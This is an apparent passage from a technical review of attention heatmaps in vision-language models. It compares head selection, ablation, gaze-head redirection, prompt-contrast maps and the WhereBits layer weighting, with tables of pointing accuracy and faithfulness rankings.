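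The selection has a weakness, though, because neither criterion checks that the cluster lies on the object. A head that puts nearly all its image attention on one corner sink also has an entropy of 0. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Bits, Not Boxes*, applied the procedure to other models and measured pointing accuracy, the share of questions for which a map's brightest token lies on the object. With LLaVA-1.5-7B on RefCOCO, the setting Kang and colleagues had used, it was 66.0%, about as good as Fu and colleagues' own method. With Qwen3-VL-8B on questions about COCO photographs, it was 2.3%, which a corner sink would explain. (Fu and colleagues read the attention after a full question, whereas the original method uses a bare description.)

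### Which heads affect the answer?

A head can attend to the object without influencing the answer. In *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) tested influence in BLIP and LLaVA-1.5-7B with pairs of similar images, such as a puppy and a goat, each lying on grass. While the model processed the goat image, they replaced one component's activity with its activity from the puppy image, then measured how far this restored the probability of "puppy".

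Some heads had large effects in every task. Golovanevsky and colleagues assign BLIP's important cross-attention heads three functions: object detection, object suppression and outlier suppression. Averaging BLIP's heads therefore mixes attention from heads with opposing functions. In LLaVA, the important heads performed only outlier suppression. This doesn't necessarily contradict Kang and colleagues, because the heads that locate objects in LLaVA may not be the ones with the largest effect in this test.

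Attention doesn't reliably identify the influential heads either. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, asked ten VLMs to name the main object in a photograph. Blocking a single head from reading the image usually made little difference. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, no head accounted for more than 5% of the answer's score in 80% of cases. Because other heads may compensate for a blocked one, Kim and colleagues blocked many different sets of heads and fitted a linear model to the results:

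$$\hat{\pi}(x) = x^{\top}\theta + b$$

The vector $x$ has a 1 for each intact head and a 0 for each blocked one. The predicted score $\hat{\pi}$ is on a scale where the real score is 1 with every head intact and 0 with every head blocked. Each number in $\theta$ is one head's estimated contribution.

Suppose two heads carry the same information and either one is enough. Blocking only one doesn't change the score, so both heads would appear useless in a test that blocks one at a time. But the fitted model uses all four combinations of blocked and unblocked heads. The score is 0 when both are blocked and 1 otherwise, so each head gets a contribution of 0.5.

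This ranking recovered 80% of the score with fewer heads than a ranking by attention or by single-head blocking. A head's attention to the image did not correlate significantly with its contribution. In the LLaVA models, heads in early layers attended strongly to the image but contributed little, and an average over all layers weights them the same as other heads.

Attention did better at the level of image tokens. Kim and colleagues estimated each image token's contribution in LLaVA-1.5-7B and found a correlation of 0.70 with a weighted attention map. This is among the most favourable results for attention in any VLM, but the task was easy and many high-attention tokens still weren't important.

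### Two per cent of the heads can produce the highlight

*Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* ranks heads by the total attention that the tokens of the model's answer give to the correct region. Masking the top 20 heads, about 2% of all heads, lowered accuracy at drawing boxes by up to 80 percentage points across eleven VLMs. The models still wrote valid coordinates, but for the wrong place. Masking 20 random heads had little effect.

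The same heads also mattered for questions that didn't ask for a box. Masking the 20 heads lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on Spatial457, a test of spatial reasoning, from 78.2% to 36.9%, while masking random heads lowered it to 76.4%.

In the paper's examples mentioned earlier, the average over all heads highlights the described object. Leaving the 20 heads out of the average removes most of that highlight. A mean map can therefore look right because of 2% of the heads, and the overlay doesn't show how few heads produced it.

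The choice of which tokens' attention to rank heads by mattered more than the other details of the ranking. Heads chosen by attention from the answer's tokens were more important to the model than heads chosen by attention from the question's tokens. Masking the heads that Kang and colleagues' criteria select also did less damage than masking the answer-token heads, so the heads with the tidiest maps weren't the most important to it.

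### Redirecting the heads

Gandikota and Bau (2026), in *Gaze Heads*, went beyond removing heads and changed where they looked. They showed Qwen3-VL-8B comic strips with six panels and asked about each panel in turn. A head's gaze score is

$$\frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6} A_{k,k}$$

where $A_{k,k}$ is its total attention on panel $k$ when the question is about panel $k$. They deliberately didn't renormalize the attention within the image, so a head that barely reads the image can't score highly.

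When the model described the whole strip, the attention of the 100 highest-scoring heads, out of 1,152, also moved from panel to panel with the text. Gandikota and Bau then forced these heads to put all their image attention on one panel and asked the model what was happening in the strip.

| Heads redirected | Answers that described the chosen panel |
|---|---|
| 100 gaze heads | 83.1% |
| Random other heads | 14.6% |
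| All heads | 0.9% |
| Chance | 16.7% |

Redirecting every head left the model unable to write coherent text. In ordinary photographs, redirecting the gaze heads to an object made the model name it 76.5% of the time, compared with 25.9% for redirecting other heads.

This is strong evidence that attention in these heads can determine what the model describes, but weaker evidence about an ordinary heatmap. The intervention blocks the heads' attention to all other panels, a far larger change than reducing attention to one highlighted patch.

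The result also varies by model. Redirecting the best set of heads in LLaVA-1.5-13B worked only 39.0% of the time, although Kang and colleagues' three heads in the same model scored 87.2% on RefCOCO. Gandikota and Bau hypothesize that results differ between models because LLaVA's image encoder stays frozen during training, but their comparison doesn't isolate this from the models' other differences.

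Different selection methods choose different sets of heads. Gandikota and Bau compared their top 100 heads with the top 100 from Kang and colleagues' method and from a third method, which selects heads with unusually high image attention. Only 13 heads appeared in all three lists.

A map made from even a well-chosen set of heads shows only part of the computation. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) finds that the published gaze heads belong to a single step, in which the model reads the region it is about to describe. Other heads bind and relay information or determine the language of the answer. Of 18 heads involved in binding, only 3 were among the 100 gaze heads, the number expected by chance.

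### Dividing out a generic prompt

Contrasting two prompts removes attention that doesn't depend on the question. Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues, whose cropping method appeared earlier, run the model once with the question and once with "Write a general description of the image." They average each layer's attention over heads, then divide the map for the question by the map for the generic prompt. A sink equally bright in both maps gets a ratio of 1, and an object that receives three times as much attention with the question gets a ratio of 3.

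Fu and colleagues show when this cancels a sink exactly. In a decoder that places the image before the text, the image tokens have the same keys under both prompts. For one head, let $s^q(n)$ and $s^g(n)$ be the scores of image token $n$ before the softmax, under the question and the generic prompt. If $P^q(n)$ and $P^g(n)$ are the token's shares of the head's image attention, then

$$d(n) = \log_2\frac{P^q(n)}{P^g(n)} = \frac{s^q(n)-s^g(n)}{\ln 2} + C$$

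where $C$ is the same for every image token. Suppose a sink adds some amount $b(n)$ to both scores. The subtraction removes it, so it can't change how the head's tokens rank.

This may no longer hold once the heads are averaged. In the example below, which uses raw attention weights, head A has no sink and head B has a strong one on a wall.

| | Wall, generic | Wall, question | Wall, ratio | Object, generic | Object, question | Object, ratio |
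|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 1.20 |
| Head B | 0.30 | 0.60 | 2.00 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 3.00 |
| Average of the heads | 0.20 | 0.33 | 1.65 | 0.055 | 0.075 | 1.36 |

The object has a higher ratio than the wall in each head, but the wall has the higher ratio after averaging. Head B roughly doubled its total attention on the image, and nearly all of that attention went to the wall, so the wall's averaged ratio depends mostly on head B and the object's mostly on head A. If the sink multiplied the wall's strength in head B by 30, removing it would change the averaged ratios to 0.94 for the wall and 1.68 for the object. Averaging the logarithms of each head's ratios ranks the object first with or without the sink.

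The problem seems small in practice. Across six models, the brightest token was never on a sink when the map made from averaged heads and all layers missed the object in a COCO photograph. Fu and colleagues' method computes the ratio separately in each head, and switching to averaged heads lowered its pointing accuracy on COCO by only 0.012.

The choice of generic prompt matters more, because contrast also removes useful attention that both prompts share. When Fu and colleagues used "Provide a short caption for the image." as the generic prompt, pointing accuracy for Qwen3-VL-2B fell from 0.819 to 0.628. The model already attended to the object when writing a caption, so dividing by that attention dimmed the object in the map. A contrasted map shows how the question changed the model's attention, so it can leave out parts of the image that the answer depended on.

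### Whether a head looks, and where

Contrast works well in some layers and poorly in others. Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues chose one layer per model by using annotated boxes. Fu and colleagues try to find the right layers without boxes, by separating two effects that a question can have on a head. It can change how much attention the image receives in total, $m$, and how that attention is distributed over the image, $P$. They measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), which expresses in bits how far one probability distribution is from another:

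$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(m^q\,\|\,m^g)}_{\text{whether to look}} + \underbrace{m^q\,\mathrm{KL}(P^q\,\|\,P^g)}_{\text{where to look}}$$

Suppose the question raises one head's attention on the image from 10% to 20%, split evenly between two patches before and after. This head has 0.064 whether-to-look bits and no where-to-look bits. Another head keeps 20% of its attention on the image, but the question shifts the split from 50–50 to 90–10. This gives it 0.106 where-to-look bits and no whether-to-look bits, and only this second change helps to locate anything.

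Two prompts can distribute attention differently even over a blank image, for example because they differ in length. Fu and colleagues therefore subtract the bits that the same prompts produce on a uniform grey image, and use the result as the head's weight, or zero if it is negative. To get each layer's weight, they add up its head weights, average the totals over 385 questions about COCO photographs, and raise the average to the fourth power, so a layer with twice as many bits counts 16 times as much. Their map, WhereBits, combines the log-ratios $d(n)$ using these head and layer weights.

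Layers with more where-to-look bits generally located objects better, with rank correlations of 0.68 to 0.92. Using whether-to-look bits instead lowered pointing accuracy on COCO by 0.108. The image's total share of attention is therefore a poor guide to which layers locate the object.

The method isn't entirely free of labels, because Fu and colleagues used annotated COCO images to set the fourth power, the generic prompt and the shade of grey. With these settings fixed, they tested two models from the Janus-Pro family, which they hadn't used during development, and both reached a pointing accuracy of 0.84 on COCO. But a strong response to the question doesn't guarantee localization. InternVL3-1B locates objects in two separate groups of layers, and the group that ranked higher in bits did worse on COCO.

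### How much does localization improve?

The plain average can locate objects less accurately than chance. On COCO questions, Qwen3-VL-8B's mean attention map peaked at the top-left token 89% of the time and on the object only 9.7% of the time. A randomly chosen token would have been on the object 19.3% of the time.

The next table gives averages over six models (five for V\*). The last column is the probability that a token on the object ranks above a token elsewhere, where 0.5 is chance.

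| Map | Pointing, COCO | Pointing, RefCOCO | Pointing, V\* | Ranking, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Mean attention | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| Mean attention, sinks masked | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.70 |
| Chefer relevancy | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.68 |
| Three heads chosen with boxes | 0.62 | 0.61 | not given | 0.81 |
| Contrasted prompts, all layers | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
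| Contrasted prompts, layer chosen with boxes | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.82 |
| WhereBits | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.84 |

Mean attention is much better at ranking tokens than at pointing to the object. Tokens on the object usually receive more attention than other tokens, but a few sinks receive even more, so the map's peak often falls outside the object. Masking the 5% of tokens that receive the most attention under the generic prompt more than doubles pointing accuracy on COCO.

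Most of the improvement comes from contrasting prompts. Doing only that, with every layer included, raises pointing accuracy on COCO from 0.22 to 0.66, and the more elaborate layer weights add another 0.06. Selecting layers doesn't help for Qwen3-VL-8B, where the contrasted map points to the object in 89.6% of cases and WhereBits in 89.1%. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, however, WhereBits raises the figure from 71.5% to 90.8%.

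A layer chosen using one dataset's bounding boxes may not suit other images. With larger input images, the layer that worked best for Qwen3-VL-2B on COCO pointed to the small objects in V\* 22.5% of the time, compared with 50.8% for WhereBits, which combines several layers.

### A better locator is not always more faithful

Fu and colleagues took the 5% of heads that WhereBits weights most and blocked them from reading the image. This changed the first word of the answer in 2% to 22% of questions, depending on the model, compared with 0.3% to 2.5% when they blocked random heads. But in 12 of 18 comparisons, blocking the heads with the most total attention on the image lowered the probability of the original answer more than blocking the WhereBits heads did.

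This seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues' finding that a head's image attention doesn't predict its contribution, but the two studies measured different things. Kim and colleagues averaged attention over all the text tokens, while Fu and colleagues used only the position that predicts the answer and blocked attention only there. A head that attends strongly to the image from an unimportant word would get a high attention score in Kim and colleagues' study but not in Fu and colleagues'.

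Fu and colleagues also ran deletion and insertion tests, ranking the maps by the insertion area minus the deletion area. They measured how much of the image was removed or restored both by the number of cells and by the estimated number of bits needed to store those cells in a compressed image. The second measure prevents a map from gaining an advantage by selecting heavily textured cells. The table shows average ranks, where 1 is best, among ten maps on COCO and eight on TextVQA. CARVE, another contrast method, averages a fixed band of deep layers.

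| Map | COCO, by cells | COCO, by bits | TextVQA, by cells | TextVQA, by bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WhereBits | 1.00 | 1.12 | 4.50 | 5.17 |
| Contrasted prompts, layer chosen with boxes | 2.75 | 2.88 | 4.50 | 5.33 |
| Contrasted prompts, all layers | 3.00 | 4.00 | 3.00 | 4.17 |
| CARVE | 3.88 | 3.25 | 1.50 | 1.33 |
| Chefer relevancy | 5.62 | 4.75 | 3.83 | 3.00 |
| Mean attention | 7.25 | 6.12 | 3.67 | 2.00 |
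| Random | 9.25 | 8.75 | 8.00 | 8.00 |

On COCO, WhereBits was significantly more faithful than mean attention in all 16 combinations of model, fill and measure. On TextVQA, mean attention ranked ahead of WhereBits, but less consistently. It was significantly better in 5 of 12 combinations and significantly worse in 2. The TextVQA test also used only three small models, with 200 questions each.

Sinks probably explain part of the reversal. On V\*, crops chosen by mean attention started in a corner of the image for 98% to 100% of questions in four of five models, and they barely improved accuracy. On TextVQA, only 5% to 46% of the crops started in a corner, and cropping by mean attention raised average accuracy from 56.4% to 63.2%, slightly above the 62.3% from WhereBits's main cropping rule.

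The log-ratio also ignores how much attention a token gets in absolute terms, which may matter on TextVQA. A token whose share of attention rises from 0.0001 to 0.001 gets the same score as one whose share rises from 0.01 to 0.1, although the second gets 100 times as much attention. CARVE limits this effect by adding a constant to the denominator, and it ranked first. But the contrasted map over all layers has no such constant and still ranked slightly ahead of WhereBits, so this effect can't fully explain the ranking. Fu and colleagues leave the cause open.

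As in the *DEX-AR* tests, better localization didn't guarantee greater faithfulness. The layer in the table's second row was selected partly by using annotated boxes, and its map did worse than mean attention on TextVQA too.
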